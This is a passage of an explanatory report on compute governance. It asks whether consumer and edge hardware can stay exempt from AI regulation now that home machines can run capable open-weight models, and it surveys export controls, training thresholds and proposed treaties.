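# Can AI governance leave consumer and edge hardware out of its scope?

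## What is compute governance, and what counts as consumer hardware?

Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and computing capacity it needs. Governments already do this, for example by restricting exports of advanced AI chips or requiring reports on models that took an exceptional amount of computation to build. Almost all such rules and proposals concern data centers. They leave out consumer hardware, meaning the gaming graphics cards, PCs, laptops and phones that companies sell to individuals, chiefly because nobody can build a leading AI model on such a device. But running an existing model takes far less computing power, and many home machines can do it. Whether the exemption still makes sense depends on this difference between building a model and running one.

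"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. Engineers count that amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's rating in operations per second is the car's speed.

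### Training a model and running it

An AI model is mainly a long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the model's many small processing units. Training sets the weights. Software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its mistakes and slightly adjusts its billions of weights to reduce those mistakes. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

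Inference happens after training, each time someone uses the model, and doesn't change the model's weights. For example, when someone asks for a travel plan, the model uses what it learned about geography, transport and food to produce an itinerary.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its number of weights. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. A sparse model still needs enough memory for all its parameters, but the amount of computation per token depends only on the active ones.

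Two rules of thumb show how far apart training and inference lie. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for every token of training text. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token the model reads or writes. Take a model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
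- Writing a 1,000-word answer of about 1,300 tokens: 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 1,300 ≈ 8 × 10¹³ FLOP.

Training the model took as much compute as generating more than 30 billion such answers. A popular service eventually generates that many, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts cumulative inference compute for widely used systems at up to several orders of magnitude above training compute. That total covers all users, though, and one person running one copy of the model needs only a tiny fraction of it.

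Training produces a file of weights, which costs much less to copy and run than it did to create. The developer decides who gets that file. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a model closed-weight when its parameters are private and people can reach it only through interfaces that the developer controls, as with Anthropic's Claude models. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one that anyone can download, run and modify. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source, since most developers who release weights keep their training code and data private.) AISI acknowledges that open weights have real uses, since an organization can run the model privately, adapt it to its own tasks and pay only for the computing. However, developers cannot undo a release. Model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face that host weights, can take a file down, and that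 stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

### Why regulators start with the chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, AI's other ingredients, because chips are detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to them) and quantifiable, and because few companies make them.

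Compute is detectable at large scale. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and while one customer is using it another cannot. Published ideas are harder to restrict, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas talent has no good unit of measurement.

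The supply chain is narrow at several points. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. NVIDIA's share of data-center graphics chip design was above 90 percent when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule confined to them would exempt nearly all chips.

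According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a government that controls compute can track it to learn who is developing AI, subsidize or withhold it to influence which projects go ahead, and limit access to it to enforce rules.

Large clusters have these properties more than individual chips do. A gaming card is as easy to count as an H100, and the supply of both depends on NVIDIA, which designs them, and TSMC, which makes them. But a single card at home draws less power than a kettle and doesn't show up on satellite images, and once a shop has sold it, only the owner can switch it off. A trained model is even harder to track. Sastry and colleagues rate models low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability, though high on concentration of supply.

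A regulator can set rules for chips, training runs or the use of models. Export controls apply to chips, as would an international chip registry, which does not yet exist. Rules on training runs usually rely on a training-compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must, for example, notify the government or test the model for dangerous abilities. Training compute is only a rough guide to those abilities, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Rules on use penalize what people do with a model or place duties on companies that offer it as a service.

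Most industries are regulated only through rules on use and on finished products. Sastry and colleagues expect AI law to include such rules, but doubt they would be enough to protect against the most serious harms. They argue for regulating training as well, because a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely difficult to find the machines running it. The same difficulty applies to models running on home hardware.

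### From phone to data center

Memory largely determines which models a device can run, because a model's weights must stay in memory while it runs. Apple's most powerful on-device model needs 12 GB, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 to Pack 12GB of RAM for Smarter Siri Features* (2026), so the iPhone 17, with 8 GB, cannot run it. The iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB. Apple does not advertise this figure, which MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) took from Apple's developer software. Phones are the most familiar edge devices, which are devices that run AI locally instead of in a data center. Other examples include cameras and cars.

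A high-end gaming card holds more. The specification page for NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB.

The next tier above gaming cards is the large-memory desktop, a workstation or small computer with roughly 100 GB or more of memory that AI can use. These machines often have unified memory, which the processor and graphics unit share. In August, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB, which it promotes as a way to run "enormous LLMs entirely on device" (LLMs are large language models). In *Apple releases new Mac Studio globally with 256 GB RAM*, Alderson (2026) gave a price of $18,299 for a 256 GB model with the largest storage drive and expected the 512 GB version in late October. Few households will own one of these machines, but any individual with the money can order one.

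An AI server packs several data-center chips into one rack-mounted machine. NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and has 640 GB of memory, or 80 GB per chip. The design is now old, and newer chips each have more than twice as much memory. A data center connects thousands of servers. The 20,000-chip cluster described above is equivalent to 2,500 eight-chip H100 servers, with 1.6 million GB of memory in total.

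So the largest desktop is close to a 2023 server on memory alone. To produce a token, a machine has to read the active weights from memory, so its memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. The RTX 5090 reads at up to 1.8 terabytes per second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. Apple's machine has sixteen times the memory but reads at 1.2 terabytes per second. It can hold a much larger model, but it will usually generate text more slowly for the same number of active parameters.

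Consumer and data-center hardware differ more sharply in the connections between chips. Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, so manufacturers give data-center chips dedicated high-speed links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The RTX 5090 does not have NVLink, so two of these cards in one PC must pass data through PCI Express, the ordinary expansion slot. Apple lets owners connect several Mac Studios by cable at up to 120 gigabits (15 gigabytes) per second, which is one eightieth of the rate at which a single Mac Studio reads its own memory. Even so, a cluster of four ran inference up to three times as fast as one machine in Apple's tests.

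There is also a contractual difference. NVIDIA's licence for the driver software on its GeForce gaming cards states that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". When NVIDIA introduced the restriction, it said it had not designed the cards for data centers. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports that many people suspected the company wanted to make customers pay for similar but more expensive chips. The clause restricts where a card may operate and does not affect which models its owner runs at home.

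### Exempt for training, used for inference

NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. Real training would run much slower, but even at that rate one card would need about 25 years to train the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Once someone has trained the model and compressed its weights to fit in the card's memory, the same card can write the 1,000-word answer in under a minute.

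The exemption for consumer hardware was designed around training. Heim and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale compute alone and concentrate on the large resources needed for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their day. The worry is about inference, such as when someone runs a downloaded open-weight model on a home PC. Rules on chips exempt the graphics card, and any duties on the training run applied to the developer before release. Rules on use do bind the user, but no company or agency can see what the user asks for.

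Sastry and colleagues recommended the exemption, but in the same paper they warned that if governments followed the advice, many AI capabilities, including risky ones, would become increasingly achievable on what they called "ungovernable" compute. The question is whether governance can still leave that hardware out now that it runs capable models, and what other controls would be needed if it does.

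## Why would governance leave personal devices out?

The exemption for personal devices comes largely from people who want governments to regulate AI chips. Sastry and colleagues, for example, argue for compute governance and then give five guidelines for limiting the harm it could do. The first is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips.

The paper argues that regulators can separate the computing that carries unusual risk from the rest, which people use for "overwhelmingly beneficial and benign purposes". Frontier training needs resources that are "unattainable for virtually all but the wealthiest consumers", and inspectors can recognize computing on that scale without much intrusion. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that helped produce the paper, gives the graphics chip in a PlayStation 5 and a small academic cluster as examples of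 hardware outside the scope of governance.

### What the exemption protects

Enforcing a rule on computing can reveal what people do with their machines. Sastry and colleagues expect that know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to identify those who rent computing capacity, would cause almost no loss of privacy for consumers if they applied only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI capacity. Cloud companies could rely on information they already have, such as how many hours a customer rents, which chips the customer uses, and how those chips are connected. Nobody keeps comparable records for home PCs, so a rule that covered them would need a new way to monitor them.

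The exemption also spares nearly everyone the cost of complying. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers who rented enough capacity to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues estimated that this much compute would cost at least $100 million and concluded that only large companies would ever buy it. Their estimate was cautious, since the inputs they list (H100 chips running at 30 percent of peak speed, at $5.60 an hour) give a price of about $520 million. At that rate, $100 million would buy only a training run the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

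The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme with a similar scope, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check for that notice before providing the chips. At first the scheme would cover only large training runs, to avoid burdening smaller organizations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule that covered every high-end chip would be a far bigger undertaking.

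Sastry and colleagues also worry that governing computing could concentrate power. Control over computing is fairly widely spread today, and a government that centralized it would hold an increasingly important economic and political resource. Powerful companies might capture the regulator, and rulers have used centralized power to suppress dissent. Hackers could also try to seize a remote off-switch built into chips, or steal the information that a monitoring scheme collects. Sastry and colleagues consider many of these dangers worst when governance covers all computing at every scale, which they say they aren't proposing.

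According to Sastry and colleagues, governments give up little safety by leaving personal devices out. Controls on chips are blunt and act long before any harm occurs, whereas lawmakers often prefer to tax or fine people afterwards. Sastry and colleagues would reserve chip controls for harms too large for anyone to pay compensation, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. They think the controls work best when the risk comes from a few general models that took enormous amounts of compute, which a gaming PC can't produce. Controls that severely affect people's privacy or access to chips also give people a motive to evade the rules.

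They did not mean the exemption to be permanent. They warn that consumer computing may become harder to separate from the AI computing that worries regulators, and they want regulators to review the details of any control at least once a year.

### The premises behind it

The case for leaving personal devices out of AI governance altogether rests on three premises, two about training and one about use:

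- Training: Only large clusters of data-center chips can produce a frontier model.
- Training: The gravest new dangers appear first in frontier models.
- Use: Once a model exists, governments can control what people do with it through its developer and the cloud companies that run it.

If all three premises are true, governments lose little by leaving personal devices alone. Open-weight models cast doubt on the premise about use, because a downloaded model can run without involving its developer or a cloud company.

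### How long would one gaming card take?

Simple arithmetic supports the premise about clusters. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. The advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second apply to much less precise 4-bit numbers and include a shortcut for skipping zeros. No chip sustains its peak rate in real training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data. At 38 percent utilization, the card would do about 8 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second. Assuming 38 percent is generous, since Sastry and colleagues assume 30 percent for H100s in a data center.

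A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what they cite for GPT-4, would then take:

10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹³) = 1.25 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 4,000 years.

Recent training runs are mostly larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading companies seldom publish these figures, and some models released since Grok 4 probably used more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

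Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run well below the frontier, which is training an open research model on donated chips. The model has 23 billion active parameters and is being trained on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena expected the main stage of training to take three months.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
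|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B (2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 years |
| Half of GPT-4's compute | 10²⁵ | 4,000 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 years |
| Frontier model of 2026 (forum estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 500,000 years |

These times are underestimates because the card has too little memory. At two bytes per weight, the Marin model's weights alone take up about 1,070 GB, while the card has 32 GB. Training also needs a good deal of memory beyond the weights. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double the card's speed, but the 10²⁵ FLOP run would still take 2,000 years.

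Buying more cards is a more serious possibility, since 4,000 could in principle finish that run in a year. Sastry and colleagues accept that nothing fundamental prevents someone from linking gaming cards into a training cluster, and that the loss of efficiency might not deter a determined group. But each RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, so 4,000 would need 2.3 megawatts before cooling. Matching the 2026 estimate in 100 days would take about 1.9 million cards and 1.1 gigawatts. Anyone who gathered that many in one place would have built a data center, with the power demand that makes data centers easy to find. The exemption therefore makes more sense as a rule about the scale of computing than about which chips count as gaming products.

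### Could volunteers pool their cards?

Owners could instead leave their cards at home and pool them over the internet to train a model. The main obstacle is bandwidth, since the machines must keep exchanging updates to the weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters by the simplest method would take 5,000 years over connections that upload 60 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home. Newer methods let each machine work alone for many steps before it sends an update, often in compressed form. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often reduce the exchanges by as much as a factor of 500.

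*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest pooled run so far by compute. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. It scored 67 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly better than a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

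Gamers could not have joined the Covenant-72B run, however, because each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are NVIDIA data-center chips. Renting eight costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz's own project pooled single data-center chips to train a 100-billion-parameter model, but it stopped after two days, having used about one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, describes a run in which more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

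Epoch AI estimates that the largest pooled training runs have grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. But it doubts that volunteers will supply enough hardware, and concludes that pooled training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak it could have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 but only a twenty-fifth of that used for Grok 4. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out the sceptics' position that frontier training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if these methods keep scaling. Both could be right, since Epoch AI's forecast stops around 2030 and the sceptics' runs to 2036.

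For now, a pooled run is easy to notice because it must recruit and coordinate strangers. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a public blockchain, and participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage locations visible to everyone on the network. Pluralis also held its run in public, with one program to authorize each machine that joined and another to collect data on how the machines were doing. A regulator could have followed either project from the outside. Stopping one might be harder. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer run would have no operator whom a government could order to shut it down, although no project was fully peer-to-peer when they wrote.

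These methods are also useful to large companies. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a system that can train a model at internet-scale bandwidth on unused chips wherever they are, including a mix of older and newer ones. A frontier training run may therefore no longer need one enormous site. But the chips in Google's example are its own data-center processors, and monitoring several data centers owned by one company is much easier than monitoring thousands of homes.

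### Do the worst dangers appear first at the frontier?

The argument for leaving personal devices out is that new abilities keep appearing first in models that few companies can afford to build. Every year, better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability, but leading developers use the same improvements in still larger training runs. A regulator who watches those companies should therefore learn of a new danger before it spreads to personal devices.

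Sastry and colleagues point out that this helps only to the extent that relative ability matters more than absolute ability. An attacker who needs the best model, for instance to get past defenders who also have one, will always need a frontier model. Someone who wants help with a fixed task, such as making a known pathogen, needs only a model that is good enough for that task. Once such a model exists, that level of ability gets cheaper every year, no matter how far the frontier advances. For fixed tasks, watching the frontier therefore gives governments time to prepare, and how much time depends on how quickly smaller models catch up.

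Specialized models are a further exception. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at the task after fewer than 10²³ operations of training. At the rate used above, 40 RTX 5090s could do that much training in at most a year, and many university departments could afford them. Biden's executive order partly addressed this by setting its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. A rule about training can set a lower threshold for a risky field, but the lower the threshold, the more the computing it covers resembles ordinary research.

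### Can governments control use without touching the device?

Governance can largely leave personal devices out when a model's weights are closed, because the company running the model can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. A government that wants to stop some use knows which company to approach. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected phones and similar devices to run a lot of AI, but not the most powerful models, which need many well-connected chips to serve their users.

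Open weights weaken this control but don't remove it. Kryś and colleagues note that running an open-weight model at scale still requires specialized hardware, which is usually in large clusters and costs more than most people can pay. A company that offers such a model to a million customers, or a criminal group that wants to run thousands of copies, will probably have to rent that hardware, and governments can regulate whoever rents it out. A person who runs one copy at home doesn't need that hardware and is beyond the reach of any provider's filters, monitoring or account bans.

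Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that compute governance could not reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small but dangerous model, and that governments would need other policies for such models. Their guideline therefore doesn't depend on the premise about use. If chip rules can't reliably reach a home PC, then extending them to home PCs would reduce privacy and centralize control of computing while adding very little safety. Some defenders of the exemption add that the people protecting against misuse will have far more computing power than anyone working at home.

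This argument is narrower than the one with three premises, and harder to refute because it can hold even if downloaded models are dangerous. It supports leaving personal devices out of rules on chips, but not out of every other kind of rule. It also makes safety depend on whether governments adopt the other policies.

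## Where do laws and proposals draw the line?

The US export controls on chips are the only current laws that describe a category resembling consumer hardware. The others leave out home PCs because they apply to companies that train models with far more compute than a home PC could supply. Most pending bills and proposals also draw the line by scale. Even the strictest draft treaty would let a hobbyist keep a dozen high-end gaming cards.

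### US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the score, which works out as:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The exporter must use whichever number format gives the highest score and leave out any speed gained by skipping zeros. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS also divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres to get its "performance density". Without a density limit, a buyer could get around the rule by ordering many smaller data-center chips instead.

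Exporters need a licence to ship a chip made for data centers to China and many other countries if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Some less dense chips need a licence too, though BIS lets exporters ship those without one under certain conditions. These controls do not apply to a chip that is "not designed or marketed" for data centers and scores below 4,800, however dense it is.

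BIS added this exemption so that the tighter limits would not gradually cover more ordinary chips. It also invited suggestions for exempting other chips that would raise no concern about training large AI systems. BIS therefore judged harmlessness in terms of training, and the rule has no separate test for how well a chip runs a finished model.

### The RTX 4090

The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2022, scores 5,285, so the exemption does not cover it. The first controls, in October 2022, did not restrict the card because they applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and gaming cards are far slower than that. BIS dropped that speed requirement a year later, after learning that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The restrictions began to apply to the RTX 4090 on November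 17, 2023, according to Walton, a hardware journalist.

BIS created a licence exception for chips like this card instead of banning its export outright. Under the exception, a company planning to ship to China notifies BIS and waits 25 days for any objection. But BIS allows only one end user per notification and does not let distributors take part, so the exception is poorly suited to a product sold to gamers through shops.

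NVIDIA instead designed a slower card for China, the RTX 4090D, which scores 4,707, just under the limit. Its chip measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.7, so a data-center product with the same chip and score would have needed a licence. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* reports that the card is about 10 percent slower than the RTX 4090 at AI work and that owners can overclock it to match the original.

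Both cards also have 24 GB of memory and read it at 1,008 gigabytes per second. Since inference depends mainly on memory, the Chinese card can run every model that the restricted one can, at nearly the same speed. NVIDIA met BIS's limit on calculation without reducing inference performance much.

The newer RTX 5090 is further over the line. Without the shortcut for skipping zeros, it performs 1,676 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 6,700. But these rules govern exports, so someone in the United States can buy an RTX 5090 without a licence and run any downloaded model on it.

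TPP also takes no account of memory, so a desktop computer's ability to hold a very large model does not raise its score.

### Changes since 2023

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's US trade group, objected that the rule covered mainstream products, because its controls applied regardless of cluster size and "for both data center and consumer products" (SIA, 2025).

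The same rule would have controlled exports of model weights, which no US chip rule had done before. But BIS limited this control to certain advanced closed-weight models, so people could still have downloaded open-weight ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, confirms that the rescission also removed the control on weights.

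The government relaxed its policy on sales to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case, instead of presuming denial, on chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The change was aimed at NVIDIA's H200, a data-center chip, but an RTX 5090 is also well below both limits.

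The conditions fit data centers much better than shops. Applicants must list remote users in China and several other countries, and the buyer must screen its customers and control who can use the chips for training or inference. A retailer selling cards to gamers could not meet either requirement.

In November, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data center that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP in total, across one site or several linked ones, which equals about 760 H100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s.

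This rule addresses inference more directly than the 2023 one did. BIS justifies it by the danger of adversaries "training or running" advanced models, and computing power counts toward the threshold whether a customer uses it for training or inference. But the rule applies only to data centers, and at a scale that no household approaches.

BIS has also made it harder for some chip designers to claim that their products are not for data centers. When a factory makes advanced chips for a designer that lacks US approval, BIS presumes the chips are powerful data-center chips unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show that they are not.

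### Would chip tracking reach gaming cards?

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would help the government find out whether exported chips have been smuggled to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Officials could choose among several methods, including periodic audits and signals that reveal a chip's location. An earlier amendment, submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), would have required chips to have a location verification mechanism before export.

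The industry has publicly questioned whether location signals would work, and SIA called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

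As introduced in May 2025, the bill defined the chips it covered by their export-control category. That would include exported gaming cards that score 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, and exclude weaker ones. The final wording could differ. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed the bill in July among three expected to be in the Senate's annual defense bill. Negotiations were continuing in November, and a final text was due in December.

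Even if the bill passes with that definition, it will not apply to cards sold within the United States. A location check on an exported card could show that the card had moved to China, but not which model it was running.

### Reporting duties and cloud customers

Biden's 2023 executive order set two reporting thresholds for general-purpose AI. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of large clusters had to report them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the cluster threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 30,000 RTX 5090s at NVIDIA's advertised rate, or more than 470,000 at the 16-bit rate used in ordinary training. The order did not exempt gaming cards by name, but nobody could have come near either threshold at home.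 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, regardless of how much computing the customer rents, and to report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks stem from an order that Trump signed in 2021, so revoking Biden's order did not remove their legal basis. The department has not finalized the rule.

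If cloud companies had to identify every foreign customer, a foreigner who rented a single chip to run an open-weight model would have to give a name and address, while one who ran the same model on a gaming card at home would not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that customers can also evade such checks by spreading their work over several cloud companies. The 2026 export rules separately introduced customer checks, but only for data centers that want advanced US chips.

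### Training thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the Act counts the compute used to fine-tune the model and generate synthetic training data, whereas most estimates of training compute cover only the main training run. The Commission can change the threshold, and some researchers have urged it to adopt 10²⁶ FLOP instead.

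People who modify a downloaded model rarely become subject to the developer's duties. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, reaching that threshold would take one RTX 5090 about 1,300 years. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. A European running an open-weight model at home for personal use therefore falls outside both sets of duties.

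California's first frontier-model bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning, and requires them to publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

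All these laws depend on developers to count their training compute honestly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures. None of the laws restricts which devices can run a model after its release, though some models trained below the compute thresholds are capable enough to matter.

### The strictest proposal

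In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a California non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². They would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into registered facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. No government has adopted the draft.

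An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so 16 of them score about 253,000, equivalent to 38 RTX 5090s or 48 RTX 4090s. Matching the 16 H100s on 16-bit training speed alone would take 76 RTX 5090s, because that card does relatively better with numbers less precise than 16-bit.

Such a limit would affect few hobbyists. At the 2025 launch price of $1,999 each, 38 RTX 5090s would cost about $76,000, and they would draw 22 kilowatts before cooling. A gamer with one card or an enthusiast with eight would be far below the limit. A single card would also need four years to reach the monitored range and 400 years to complete a banned training run.

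Pooling cards over the internet would be legally riskier. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to run the same job, even in different places. A project like the one Snewin describes, with more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards, would almost certainly exceed the limit.

The draft would still leave a good deal of inference unmonitored. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s, one fewer than the limit, have nearly 1,200 GB of memory in total, enough to hold Open Athena's 535-billion-parameter model uncompressed. Someone running a downloaded model on them would not have to register the cluster.

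The table lists each instrument's line and how it treats inference as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Line | Consumer hardware | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | In force | 4,800 TPP for chips not designed or marketed for data centers; lower limits for data-center chips | Exempt by description below 4,800; exports of the RTX 4090 and 5090 restricted | No limits on home use |
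| US remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | 12 million TPP serving companies from China or other embargoed countries | Outside, because the rule applies to data centers | Covered in large data centers |
| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation | Export-control category (2025 text) | Would cover exported high-end gaming cards | Not covered |
| Biden's executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations for training; 10²⁰ per second for clusters | Outside by scale | Not covered by the training line |
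| US cloud customer rule | Proposed in 2024, not final | Any foreign customer | Outside, because it applies to rented computing | Identity checks would apply |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP for training | Outside by scale | Personal use exempt from users' duties |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations for training | Outside by scale | Duties fall on developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations for training | Outside by scale | Duties fall on developers |
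| MIRI's draft treaty | Not adopted | 16 H100-equivalents; 10²⁴ FLOP for training | Outside up to about 37 RTX 5090s | Monitored only in larger clusters |

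## How capable is a model that fits on one gaming card, laptop or phone?

On broad tests, the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card have recently matched frontier models released about a year earlier. Phones run much smaller models, which score far lower.

### What decides whether a model fits?

A graphics card works fastest when everything the model needs is in the card's own memory. Epoch AI adds up three items:

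memory needed = weights + working memory + overhead

Weights usually take the most space. Developers commonly publish them at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Owners shrink models through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits at some loss of quality. A typical 4-bit version needs about 0.54 bytes per weight.

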